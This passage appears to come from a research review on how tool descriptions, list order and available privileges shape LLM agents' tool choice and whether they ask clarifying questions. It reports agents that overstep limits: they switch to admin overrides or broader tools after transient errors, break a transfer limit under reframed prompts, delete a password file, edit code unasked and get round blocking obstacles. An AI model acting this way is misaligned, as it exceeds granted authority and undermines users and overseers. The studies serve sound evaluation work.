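How the user presents the details also affects which tool a model chooses. Li and colleagues asked for a change to a software project, giving its owner and its name either separately or as a single path. When the details were separate, all five models preferred a tool with two separate parameters to one with a single combined parameter. When the details were in a path, that preference weakened in every model, and Qwen3.7-Plus switched to the tool with the combined parameter. This resembles the structural alignment that led models to call the wrong console's tool, but here either tool would have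 worked.

### The order of the list

Order matters more when the tools' definitions are more alike. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, five models chose between two order-placing tools that differed only in the server's name or the tool's name. All five called the one listed first at least 92% of the time. Wang got similar results for identical listings, where the first tool's share was roughly 86% and the second's 14%.

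The same model can prefer the first tool in one test and a later one in another. In Wang's exploratory trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. In Li and colleagues' order-placing test, it always chose the first tool unless the parameters differed. The two studies used different prompts and tasks, and nobody has isolated the cause. Because the preference may change with the prompt, a developer can't correct for order by learning which position a model prefers and placing a tool there.

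Order matters less when the model has another basis for choosing between the tools. Li and colleagues had models choose between two email tools that differed in all four respects. For the four models with precise estimates, position had less effect than the parameters. In Wang's experiment, the advantage of being listed first fell from 72 points to zero for GPT-5.4 nano when one of the tools did not cover the place or language that the request needed.

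### When wording outweighs fit

A clear requirement can override these preferences. Li and colleagues gave one of two email tools an optional field for copying in a second person. When the request asked for a copy, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second. But when that tool also used the name "recipient_id", three of the models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials. In the rest, they picked the other tool, which had no field for the requested copy.

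Praise can have a similar effect. Wang tested tools whose numerical limits were too small for the task, such as an email tool that could reach three people when the user needed to reach 120. Across these tasks, GPT-5.4 nano chose the inadequate tool in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it. For GPT-5.4 mini, tested on fewer tasks, the figure rose from 0% to 21%. Neither model chose a tool with the wrong geographical coverage or language, with or without praise.

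The worst results came from tasks that needed a conversion or a close comparison. Given a 300-megabyte file and a choice between tools with limits of 5 megabytes and 2 gigabytes, nano picked the one with the smaller limit in half the trials even without praise, and in 80% with it. So praise seems to have the most influence when the right tool is harder for the model to identify. Listing the limits as separate fields, with no sales text, raised nano's correct choices on numerical tasks from 49% to 88%.

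These errors are more serious than a preference for one weather service over another, because the user doesn't get what they asked for. But they are not evidence that the model misread the request.

### Choosing at random among suitable tools

Blankenstein and colleagues propose a two-step remedy. A small model first picks out the tools that can do the job, and the system then chooses one at random. Position and wording can't influence the random choice, although they might still influence the first step.

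They tested Qwen3-14B as the filter on 1,000 requests. Of the tools it kept, 99.6% were suitable, and it kept 88.6% of all the suitable ones. It did worst when exactly two tools were suitable. On 137 of those 300 requests it kept only one, so the draw had no effect. If the filter regularly drops the same service, it reintroduces the bias. When the researchers applied the remedy to GPT-4.1 mini, its choices became much more even, but one weather service remained underused, perhaps because the model had trouble calling it correctly.

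Faghih and colleagues suggest instead basing the choice on records of how tools have performed. This would expose a tool that works less well than its description claims. It would do little for an ambiguous request, because a deletion would be recorded as a success even if it removed the wrong files.

The random draw has a similar weakness. For "Clean up the report folder", a filter that selects tools capable of doing the job might reasonably keep both a delete tool and a sorting tool. The draw would delete files half the time. With the earlier probabilities of 0.4 for deletion and 0.6 for reorganising, it would match the user's intention in 50% of cases, whereas always reorganising would match it in 60%. Choosing at random is fair to competing providers, but it gives no preference to a reading that is more likely or less harmful if wrong. The filter could still help detect ambiguity, since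 keeping two tools with different effects is a sign that the request is ambiguous.

### When each tool serves a different reading

Suppose the delete tool's description is "Clean up a folder by removing old files" and the sorting tool's is "Sort files by date". The first is closer to the user's words, so a model that favours similar descriptions would tend to delete. If the developer moved the phrase "clean up" to the sorting tool's description, the model might sort instead. The request and the available actions would be the same, so the wording alone would have changed how the agent read the request, or at least which reading it acted on.

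By the probability rule, the wording of a tool's name or description should usually not affect how the agent reads a request, because that wording doesn't depend on what the user wants. An exception is a product that shows its users the same words. If an application has a "Clean up" button that deletes old files, someone who types "clean up" there may well mean deletion.

List order is even weaker evidence, since an alphabetical list puts delete_file before move_file whatever the user wants. Li and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the possible harm. If the user meant deletion with probability 0.4 and moving with probability 0.6, and the agent otherwise chose each tool in those proportions, the log-odds of deletion would be ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41. In their test with two email tools that differed in all four respects, being listed first added between 0.71 and 2.46 to a tool's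 log-odds for the four models with precise estimates. The same increase here would raise the chance of deletion from 40% to between 58% and 89%.

That calculation uses figures from tools that do the same thing, and the true effect could be much smaller. A model might be more cautious about permanently deleting something than about choosing between two ways to send an email, or it might ask which action the user wants. In most of these experiments the model had no reason to ask, because any of the tools would have satisfied the user.

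There is also reason to expect some effect when a request is ambiguous. Order and praise had the most influence when the model had little else to decide by, because the tools were equivalent or hard to compare, and an ambiguous request also gives the model little to decide by. But a model choosing between readings can choose wrongly, which isn't possible when the choice is between equivalent tools.

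### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given the same ambiguous request to agents with different sets of several tools and recorded which reading they acted on. The closest study, *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026), kept a software task fixed, varied the tools, and coded the agents' interpretation of a rule separately from their actions. However, the task was impossible rather than ambiguous, and no condition had more than seven valid runs.

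Research on ambiguous requests has tended to keep the tools fixed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an office agent with email, calendar and ticket tools, instructed to ask a short question if a request was ambiguous. Ambiguous requests were the riskiest kind of trap in the test, with unwanted side effects in 38.8% of runs, compared with an average of 8.4% for the other kinds. Because every model had the same tools, the results can't show whether a different set would have led to different readings.

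Studies of near-duplicate tools have the opposite gap, since their requests are mostly clear. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) tests a search system that finds tools for an agent, using only 15 requests. For a request to schedule a meeting and send invitations, the system ranked a tool for responding to meetings above the correct tool for creating an event. The wrong tool's description mentioned scheduling and sending a response, so it shared more wording with the request. Similar wording might also favour a tool with a different function in the case of the report folder. But the error in this test occurred in the search, before any agent chose a tool.

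Rewriting descriptions to make similar tools easier to tell apart is an obvious precaution, but it may not be easy to automate. *JTPRO* (2026) describes a method that revises prompts and tool descriptions together. In a collection of 500 tools, 109 belonged to 37 groups with confusingly similar names. The revision made the descriptions more distinct in only six of those groups. The measure was text similarity, which doesn't show how many wrong choices the changes would prevent.

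Existing methods could directly test whether the order and descriptions of tools change how an agent reads a request. A researcher could send "Clean up the report folder" to an agent with a delete tool and a sorting tool, reverse their order as Faghih and colleagues did, and swap the phrase "clean up" between the two descriptions. The agent would need to be allowed to ask a question, and it would need to state what it thinks the user wants before seeing the results of any call. The order or the swap would have changed the agent's reading only if the stated goal changed along with the call.

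## When a stronger or broader tool is on offer

Two tools that can both fulfill a request may differ greatly in what else they can do. Suppose a user asks, "How many unread emails do I have?" One tool counts the unread messages in a folder. Another can also report the count, but it can search, move and delete messages across the whole account.

An agent might call the broader tool because it has misread a modest question as a larger request, such as sorting out the inbox. It might also understand the question correctly and choose whichever tool seems most likely to work. Only a change in how the agent reads the request counts as steering, but in both cases the agent uses more access than the question requires. Which one happened can't be determined from the call alone.

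### Six kinds of unsuitable tool

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, gave agents 12 ordinary tools for weather, mathematics, files, search and databases, and planted altered copies among them. Each copy had one deliberate flaw, so a call to it would show what the model had overlooked. There were six kinds of flaw:

| Kind of planted tool | How it differs from the ordinary tool | A request on which a model called it |
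|---|---|---|
| Semantic decoy | It has a similar name, but its description admits that it returns old, stored data | The latest exchange rate |
| Parameter trap | It requires a value the agent cannot supply, such as an access key | The weather in Delhi |
| Capability mirage | Its description exaggerates its powers | 5 miles in kilometres |
| Prerequisite blindness | It needs a login that its description leaves out | Reading a local notes file |
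| Temporal decoy | It carries an outdated year or version | The latest news on a climate summit |
| Granularity trap | It handles only one fixed case | A five-day forecast for Mumbai |

Some of these errors are debatable. In the last example, the planted tool was a forecast tool for Mumbai with no other settings, which is not an absurd choice when the request is for a Mumbai forecast.

Eight models attempted 120 tasks, three times each. In the main condition, each task came only with the kinds of planted tool that Anand and Chattaraj had assigned to it. In a second condition, every task came with all six. They measured susceptibility as the share of a model's tool calls that went to planted tools, averaged over tasks:

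| Model | Assigned kinds only | All six kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.034 | 0.018 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.049 | 0.077 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.178 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.291 | 0.715 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.311 | 0.244 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.378 | 0.167 |

In the main condition, susceptibility ranged from 0.010 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.378 for Llama 3.1 8B. The two Claude models were the least susceptible, but among the other models, general strength predicted susceptibility poorly. GPT-4.1 did slightly worse than Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than the cheaper Flash.

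### Why exaggerated descriptions catch strong models

One of the easy tasks was "Convert 5 miles to kilometres". The ordinary unit converter was the only correct tool, but GPT-4.1 called advanced_convert_units, whose description advertised research-grade accuracy on the hardest cases. The request has only one sensible reading, and nothing suggests that the model interpreted it as anything more than a simple conversion.

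The six hosted models, commercial ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were most likely to call a flawed tool when its capabilities were exaggerated. On average, they called such a tool, a capability mirage, on 21.6% of the tasks that included one, compared with 9.4% for tools with an undisclosed login and less than 3% for each of the other four kinds. The two small open models called nearly every kind fairly often. For example, Llama 3.1 8B called the outdated tool on 25.5% of tasks, compared with 0.9% for the hosted models.

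This is probably because the definitions of the other four kinds include the fact that rules the tool out. A model that reads carefully can check the word "2023" or a required access key against the request. The definition of a capability mirage gives only a reason to prefer the tool, and the definition of a tool with an undisclosed login doesn't mention the login. Careful reading therefore helps least with these two kinds, which misled hosted models most often.

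This also makes a capability mirage the most excusable of the six choices. The advanced converter would give the right answer if its description were true. A model that calls it has trusted that description, much as models did when researchers edited the descriptions of equivalent tools.

Anand and Chattaraj also tested whether strong models avoided planted tools only because they spotted suspicious phrases. They reran the main condition with softer descriptions, such as "optimized variant with extended precision" for an advanced tool. Average susceptibility among Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed, from 0.079 to 0.075. GPT-4.1 still called capability mirages on 49.2% of the relevant tasks, down from 57.9%. Exaggerated claims can make a tool seem either more attractive or more suspicious, so softening them may have had two opposite effects that partly cancelled out.

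The choice of tool sometimes affected whether the model completed the task. When a model called a planted tool but later switched to a correct one, it completed the task 52% of the time, compared with 16% when it didn't switch. Some of that gap is probably due to differences in ability, because the models that recovered most often were also better at the tasks.

### More kinds of decoy, fewer errors

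When planted tools were added so that every task came with all six kinds, susceptibility fell for five of the six hosted models and rose only for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Anand and Chattaraj suggest that the extra competition led capable models to read the descriptions more carefully. As evidence, they note that every model called capability mirages less often, with GPT-4.1's rate falling from 57.9% to 28.6% of the relevant tasks. The two rates are not quite comparable, because the main condition included mirages only on the tasks assigned to them, while the second included one on every task. The fall in overall susceptibility is better evidence, since it was measured on the same 120 tasks in both conditions.

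The models may have made fewer errors because they read more carefully, or because an ordinary tool surrounded by six odd variants stands out as the standard one. To separate these explanations, a researcher could add several capability mirages and no other kind of decoy. If models still made fewer errors, the effect would not require a variety of decoys.

The small models did not benefit in the same way. Qwen3-8B's susceptibility more than doubled as it repeatedly called planted tools. Llama's fell, but only because it made so few calls of any kind that it completed just 4% of the tasks. Adding the same tools can therefore make one model more discriminating and overwhelm another.

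### When every tool would work

The planted tools had flaws, so calling one was usually a mistake by any standard. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) studied tools that could each do the job alone but differed in how much authority they carried. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios, each with three narrower tools and three broader ones.

In one scenario, the user wants to change an employee's manager in the company's records. A narrower tool makes the change through the personnel system, which checks it and notifies the people concerned. A broader one writes directly to the employee database and skips those checks.

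Over-privileged tool selection means using a tool with more authority or reach than the task needs while a sufficient narrower tool is available. Yang and colleagues define it step by step. Let U be the set of sufficient tools that the agent has not yet ruled out, and let p(t) be the privilege level of tool t. Choosing tool h is over-privileged if:

there is a tool ℓ in U with p(ℓ) < p(h)

In practice, they treat any narrower tool that the agent hasn't tried as still available. If there are three narrower tools, for example, calling a broader one counts as over-privileged when the agent has tried only two of them, but not when it has tried all three.

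Each of the eleven models tested had up to five turns per scenario. Six models made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of scenarios, including Qwen3-8B (64.9%) and Llama 3.1 8B (55.9%). Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10%.

These rates depend heavily on how the test's tools responded to a first call. The first call to each narrower tool always returned a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, but a second call would have succeeded. The broader tools worked the first time.

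### What a temporary failure does

GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one narrower tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Assuming no other runs ended along the way, these are 0.9% of all scenarios, 2.4% of those remaining after one narrower tool, and 6.7% of those remaining after two. Some runs must have ended earlier because the model retried a tool and succeeded, so the true increase was probably steeper.

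In one transcript that Yang and colleagues published, a user asked Qwen3-4B to correct the publication time of an article. The model called the ordinary editing tool, received an error, and reasoned that "maybe the admin override or superuser patch could work". It then changed its method but not its goal, using the override to make exactly the correction the user had requested. A single transcript is weak evidence, and written reasoning may not show why a model acted, but this transcript fits the wider pattern.

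Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, provide stronger evidence. They reran all 544 scenarios on eight models and recorded when each model first called a broader tool. The table gives percentages of scenarios:

| Model | Broader tool on the first call | Broader tool before trying all three narrower ones | Broader tool at any point | Completed without a broader tool |
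|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.1 | 56.6 | 70.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 5.9 | 63.4 | 87.7 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 69.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.0 | 18.6 | 62.9 | 3.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.6 | 18.0 | 87.3 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.3 | 38.4 | 77.2 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.9 | 5.7 | 16.0 | 50.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 7.9 | 11.9 |

The first column matters most for interpretation because it shows which tool each model chose before anything had gone wrong. Seven of the eight models chose a broader tool first in fewer than one scenario in ten, which is evidence against the idea that powerful tools make agents inflate modest requests. Parkinson and colleagues also ran the three smallest models without any failures. Under that condition, Qwen3-8B used a broader tool in 8.1% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B in 6.1%, so most of their over-privileged choices were reactions to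 errors. However, the requests in ToolPrivBench are specific, and powerful tools may influence an agent more when a request is vague.

The published definition also leaves out some uses of broader tools. By that definition, Kimi K2.5 made an over-privileged choice in only 18.0% of scenarios, but it used a broader tool in 87.3%. It usually tried each of the three narrower tools once before turning to a broader one, although repeating an earlier call would have worked.

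Llama's rate was 12.9% in the rerun and 55.9% in the original study, a gap that remains puzzling. In the rerun, it almost never moved to a broader tool after a failure, though it sometimes called a tool that didn't exist, which ended the run. The two studies ran the model on different software, which may account for part of the gap. Either way, a single score for Llama would be unreliable.

### Authority as a cost

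A simple model of the choice shows how failures could have this effect without changing the reading. Suppose an agent scores each tool as:

score = P(the tool achieves the goal) − cost of its extra authority

In a made-up example, an agent scores each tool by its chance of working, minus a penalty for any extra authority the tool carries. A narrower tool with a 0.90 chance and no extra authority scores 0.90. A broader tool with a 0.92 chance and a penalty of 0.05 scores 0.87, so the agent picks the narrower one. If an error then lowers its estimate for the narrower tool to 0.60, the agent switches to the broader one, though its goal hasn't changed. An agent that gave no weight to authority would pick the broader tool from the start.

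Parkinson and colleagues tried to change both parts of this calculation, although they did not describe it that way. In one condition, they labeled each tool's description with its type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. In another, they told the model to use the minimum necessary permissions and, after a failure, to retry the tool or try others at the same level. The labels make each tool's authority more visible, and the advice about retrying gives the model a reason to think a narrower tool may still work.

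For Qwen3.5-397B, the labels halved over-privileged choices, from 38.4% to 19.1%. But the share of scenarios it completed without a broader tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%, because the model mostly tried more of the narrower tools before turning to a broader one. The instruction alone reduced over-privileged choices to 9.9% and raised completions without a broader tool to 39.5%. With both the labels and the instruction, the figures were 2.9% and 51.1%. Labels showing an irrelevant fact, the tool's typical response time, did not reduce over-privileged choices in any model, so the content of the privilege labels must have mattered.

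These results fit an agent that weighs authority but also doubts a tool that has just failed. They don't show how much the advice to retry contributed, because the instruction also included general advice to be cautious. The standard prompt may also have encouraged switching, since it allows the model to "retry or try alternative tools" after a failure and does not mention authority.

Caution can also leave tasks unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a broader tool, but it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios with either kind of tool. It typically tried each narrower tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. A user might well prefer that to an unrequested override, but a second attempt would have served them better than either.

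### A payment agent with a fixed limit

In ToolPrivBench, no rule prohibits the broader tools. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave models an explicit rule and tested whether having a tool made them break it. The models handled simulated bank transfers under a fixed limit per transaction. With 50 prompts of each kind, Yu and colleagues compared a plain request with four other framings. The table shows the percentage of runs with a transfer tool in which the model broke the policy or tried to:

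| How the prompt presented the transfer | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63 | 0 |
| An internal adjustment | 85 | 76 |
| A task that first needs arithmetic | 82 | 57 |
| A request backed by apparent authority | 44 | 26 |
| An emergency | 12 | 18 |

Describing the transfer as an internal adjustment raised violations from 63% to 85% for Llama and from 0% to 76% for Mistral. The models had the tool in all of these runs, so the rise shows the effect of the wording. Measuring the effect of the toolset would require a comparison with a text-only condition, in which the models had the same prompts and policy but no tools.

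That comparison has a serious confound. A model that can only write text can't make a transfer, so it can't commit the violation that Yu and colleagues counted when models had tools. They acknowledge this, describing such violations as not applicable to the text-only runs. They could still measure whether a text-only model's written answer broke the policy. Llama's answers never did, but Mistral's did in 18% of the arithmetic prompts and 18% of the emergencies. The paper's summary nevertheless describes both models as perfectly compliant without tools. A fairer baseline would ask the text-only model to approve or decline each transfer, so that it could make the same wrong decision in words.

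Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, identify another missing condition, in which the model can see the tools but must reply in prose. They tested it on eight open models using harmful requests. Compared with ordinary conversation, refusals fell by 6 to 39 percentage points when tools were visible and the prompt did not tell the model to call them. This suggests that seeing a tool can by itself reduce refusals. The size of the effect is less certain, because they used a judge model to score ordinary conversations but scored the tool conditions by looking for particular tool calls.

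Comparing a model's words and actions within the same run avoids unequal conditions. *Mind the GAP* (2026) measures how often an agent refuses in text but makes the forbidden call anyway. In such a run, the model must have recognised the request well enough to refuse it, so a changed reading probably does not explain the call. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a benchmark of 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three, also provides evidence that refusing in text does not reliably carry over to tool calls.

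Misinterpretation could still have played a part in the payment experiment. An agent told that a transfer is an internal adjustment might conclude that the limit doesn't apply. It would then be misreading the policy rather than the request, since the user wants the same amount moved in either case. Yu and colleagues did not ask the models how they understood the limit, so their results can't distinguish such a misreading from a decision to complete the task despite the rule. Both models are also several generations old, and results from one kind of task may not apply to others.

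### When the request leaves its scope open

Agents choose broad options far more often when the request is vague. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on choosing a skill, a written guide that tells an agent how to do a type of task and what it may use. For email, the options included email-observe, which reports folders and unread counts, and email-manage, which can search and process messages in bulk across the account. Claude Opus 4.7 chose an overly broad skill for 3.3% of requests when the necessary scope was clear, and for 77.3% when the wording implied a broader scope than the task needed. All ten models had failure rates between 75% and 88% on the latter kind of request.

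This is better evidence for a broader reading than anything in ToolPrivBench, because no tool had failed and the models changed their choices when the wording changed. Some of the broad choices may have been right, though. If a user writes, "What's going on with my email?", an unread count might be enough, but a reasonable assistant could think the user wants to know what the messages say. Li and colleagues decided in advance that the narrowest sufficient skill was correct. Two of them agreed on 96.5% of the labels in a sample, which shows that the labels were consistent, but real users might have meant something broader.

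Convenience is another explanation. Li and colleagues deliberately made the broader options easier to use, with fewer details for the agent to supply, and the description of email-manage mentions this. The researchers also told the model to reply with only the name of one skill, so it couldn't ask about the scope or say how it had understood the request. Most importantly, both kinds of option were always available. To show that the broad skill changed how models read the request, the researchers would have had to remove that skill and test whether models then described the same request as a smaller task.

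Agents have also caused real damage in tests similar to the report-folder example. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to tidy a folder that held two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of some passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords. All of these agents could run general commands on the computer, which made deleting everything as easy as deleting the junk.

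Qu and colleagues tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on paired versions of the same scenarios. It went beyond the request in 0.0% of runs when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, and in 17.1% when they removed only that passage. The tools were the same in both versions, so the agent must have been relying on the prompt to judge how far the request extended. Agents with the same underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also overstepped at different rates depending on which product they ran in, from 1.1% to 27.7% of runs. These products differ in their instructions and permission settings as well as their tools, so the range doesn't show how much the tools alone contributed.

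Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, come closest to separating a broader reading of the request from a determination to finish the task. They took 100 real coding sessions, stopped each one partway, and had another model play the user from there. In one scenario, the user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow, and never requested a change. Kimi K3 edited files anyway in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one of these sessions, Kimi K3 reasoned that the user wanted "an explanation/options, and possibly implementation". It seems to have read a question as a larger request, much as a listener might take "Can you put the cube inside the can?" as an instruction.

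Some of those edits were minor. A person checked ten of the sessions and disagreed with the automatic judge three times, each time over changes to comments or documents that did not affect how the software worked. The experiment also had no condition without editing tools, so it doesn't show that having them caused the broader reading.

In another scenario, the user did want a change, but an obstacle blocked it. The three models got round the obstacle in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. They didn't need to read the request more broadly to do this, since the user had asked for the change, and a preference for finishing the task explains the behaviour better. Lim and Neo then added a rule to the project's instructions against getting round such obstacles. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely, while Kimi K3 still did it in 13 sessions. The two models that stopped may have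 previously mistaken the obstacle for a fault to repair. If so, they had understood what the user wanted but misjudged what they were allowed to do to achieve it.

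## Whether the agent has a way to ask

An agent that cannot tell how far a request extends could ask the user, but some of the agents described so far had no way to ask. In the test of narrow and broad email skills, for example, the model had to reply with only the name of one skill.

The developer decides whether an agent can ask the user a question. In an ordinary chat, the agent can ask in plain text because a person will read its reply. That doesn't work if the software accepts only tool calls, or if it treats a plain reply as the end of the task. In those cases, the developer can add a tool that passes a question to the user and returns the answer.

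A tool for asking questions lets the user choose between readings of a request, but only if the agent notices that there is more than one. Missing information is easier to notice when it leaves a parameter empty. *Learning to Ask* (Wang et al., 2024) proposed prompting the model to ask whenever an unclear instruction got in the way of a tool call, and missing information was the most common problem in its instructions. *When2Call* likewise gives credit for requesting a missing detail. But "Clean up the report folder" may leave no parameter empty. A delete tool can make deletion a more attractive reading, and once the agent has decided that the user wants deletion, it can look up a path for delete_file and has no obvious reason to ask.

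### Agents with an ask_user tool

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three models a tool called ask_user. According to its description, the model should use it to ask the user a clarifying question when a task is ambiguous or needs a specific detail. The tool takes the question as a required parameter and background as an optional one. A simulated user replies with the missing information.

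The tasks came from existing benchmarks, with one or more details about the goal, input, constraints or background removed from the instructions. In one task with an unclear goal, the user wants data in a format suitable for spreadsheets but no longer specifies CSV. All three models produced JSON, a format meant for programs. In a task with an unclear input, the user mentions "the customer database" but not which table to use.

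Each model worked through 100 sessions of simulated office work:

| Model | Sessions with a question | Total questions | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 89 | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 23 | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0 | None asked |

The prompt also told the models that an automatic grader would look for exact answers, that the task might lack critical information, and that they should use ask_user to get it. The rates therefore reflect both the tool and this advice, and the models might have asked less often with the tool alone. Even with both, Gemini 3 Flash didn't ask. Not asking wasn't always a mistake, though, because agents can complete some of the tasks without the missing information.

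Claude completed 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 only 3%, although GPT-5.2 asked more often. The quality of the questions seems unlikely to explain this gap, although Gulati and colleagues suggest that it may matter more than the number. They describe GPT-5.2's questions as more specific, and the simulated user was set up to supply the missing details in any case.

To measure what an answer is worth, the researchers disabled the tool and inserted the missing detail into the conversation themselves, as a message from the user. They did so at set points, measured against the number of actions the model normally took with complete instructions. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

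| Tasks and missing detail | Never supplied | Supplied at 10% | Supplied at 50% | Supplied at 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool tasks, goal | 40 | 78 | 44 | 39 | 80 |
| Short tool tasks, input | 33 | 46 | 36 | 25 | 57 |
| Coding tasks, goal | 46 | 86 | 67 | 71 | 83 |
| Coding tasks, input | 63 | 100 | 79 | 75 | 83 |

On short tasks, learning the goal early almost eliminated the harm from the vague instruction, but most of that benefit was gone if the agent learned it only halfway through. An agent that misreads the goal bases everything that follows on that mistake, so asking early can save a lot of work. If an input is missing instead, the agent can sometimes find it by exploring.

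On coding tasks, an answer helped even at the 90% point, for all four kinds of missing detail. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. Each coding result also comes from a small sample of 12 to 31 combinations of model and task.

The office tasks used for the asking sessions were so hard that models seldom succeeded even with complete instructions, and supplying a missing goal at any point made no measurable difference. The finding that models ask too late therefore combines data on when models asked questions during office tasks with data on how much answers helped on mostly different tasks.

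### Adding a separate questioner

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, came closer to isolating the effect of having a way to ask. They used τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop and an airline, and made the customers' instructions vague. They added a second, smaller model that read the result of each tool call and could ask the customer a question.

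Without this second model, the agent succeeded on 15.4% of tasks. Adding an untrained version did not help. The agent succeeded on 14.9% of tasks, even though the second model stepped in about four times per task. Deng and colleagues then trained the second model to ask questions whose answers made the customer's true goal easier to predict. After training, it stepped in only 1.3 times per task, and the agent's success rate rose to 17.8%.

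The gain is small, about two more successes in each run of the 115 shop tasks and one or two more in each run of the 50 airline tasks. The arrangement also differs from an ask_user tool because a separate model decides when to ask, and only after a tool call. By then, an agent with a delete tool might already have removed the files.

A cleaner comparison would keep the model, the prompt and the other tools fixed, and add only ask_user. Half the runs could also include advice to ask, to separate the advice's effect from the tool's. Testing the folder request this way could show whether a delete tool discourages questions by making the request seem clear.

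### Acting too soon and asking needlessly

An agent can avoid acting on a misreading by asking about everything, so a fair test has to count needless questions as well as questions the agent should have asked but didn't, as *Task Success Is Not Enough* does. Its office agents were instructed to ask a short question instead of guessing, and they asked in plain text, without a special tool.

Eleven models each attempted 45 ambiguous tasks, for a total of 495 runs. In one task, the user wants Alice's "Q3 Plan" email forwarded, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The scoring software counts any successful change to the data as acting before asking. It ignores the agent's wording, so an agent that forwards an email and then apologises for guessing still fails.

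By this measure, models acted before asking in 192 runs (the 38.8% reported earlier). In another 281, they changed nothing and ended with a question that distinguished at least two candidates, such as the two emails. In the remaining 22, they changed nothing and didn't ask such a question.

The rate of acting too soon ranged from 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. It varied even more with how the data was arranged. Models acted too soon in 10.6% of runs when the possible targets were largely isolated items, but in 76.1% when they belonged to something larger, such as an email thread or a series of meetings. Only eight tasks were of the second kind, so the exact figure for those is uncertain.

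The researchers measured needless questions on 156 tasks with clear instructions. They counted a question as needless if the agent changed nothing, failed the task and ended its reply with a question. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most careful model on ambiguous tasks, asked needlessly most often, at 17.3%. Gemini 3 Flash did so least often, at 2.6%, but acted too soon on 40.0% of ambiguous tasks.

Some of these labels are open to dispute. When volunteers judged a sample, most thought a question was necessary for 10 of 13 tasks labelled ambiguous and 8 of 48 labelled clear, so some of the "needless" questions may have been reasonable.

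The researchers also used a stricter prompt to tell three models to stop and ask before contacting anyone outside the organisation or changing anything the user had not named. This reduced the share of runs with unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but the share of tasks completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. A run ended when the model asked a question, as nobody was there to answer. A real user could have replied "yes" and let the agent continue, so the prompt would probably reduce task completion by less in practice.

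### Questions that miss the gap

An agent also has to ask about the right thing. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that operate a web browser. They took 74 tasks and had a language model play 44 people, each of whom rewrote the instruction in their own words. These people often left out requirements, as a real user might. Each agent had nine tools, including ask_user, and could ask up to five questions.

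On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while the other seven models each asked in 5% of runs or fewer. These rates cover all the reworded information tasks, including some whose wording left nothing out, so a low rate is not necessarily a failure. Both models asked more often when the task involved an action such as booking or sending, in 53.5% and 49.3% of runs respectively. Many of the questions on action tasks were only requests for confirmation. Agents asked in 78% of runs when the user wanted to review something before it went ahead, compared with 16% when the user told them to act.

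Across all models and tasks, agents asked 609 questions. Only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Even when agents asked about an omitted requirement on information tasks, they went on to meet it in only 10 of 33 cases.

Li and colleagues then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. On the reworded requests, the average share of each task completed fell from 43.4% to 42.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. On action tasks with the original, complete instructions, completion fell from 58.3% to 47.2%. Five runs changed from success to failure, and one changed from failure to success.

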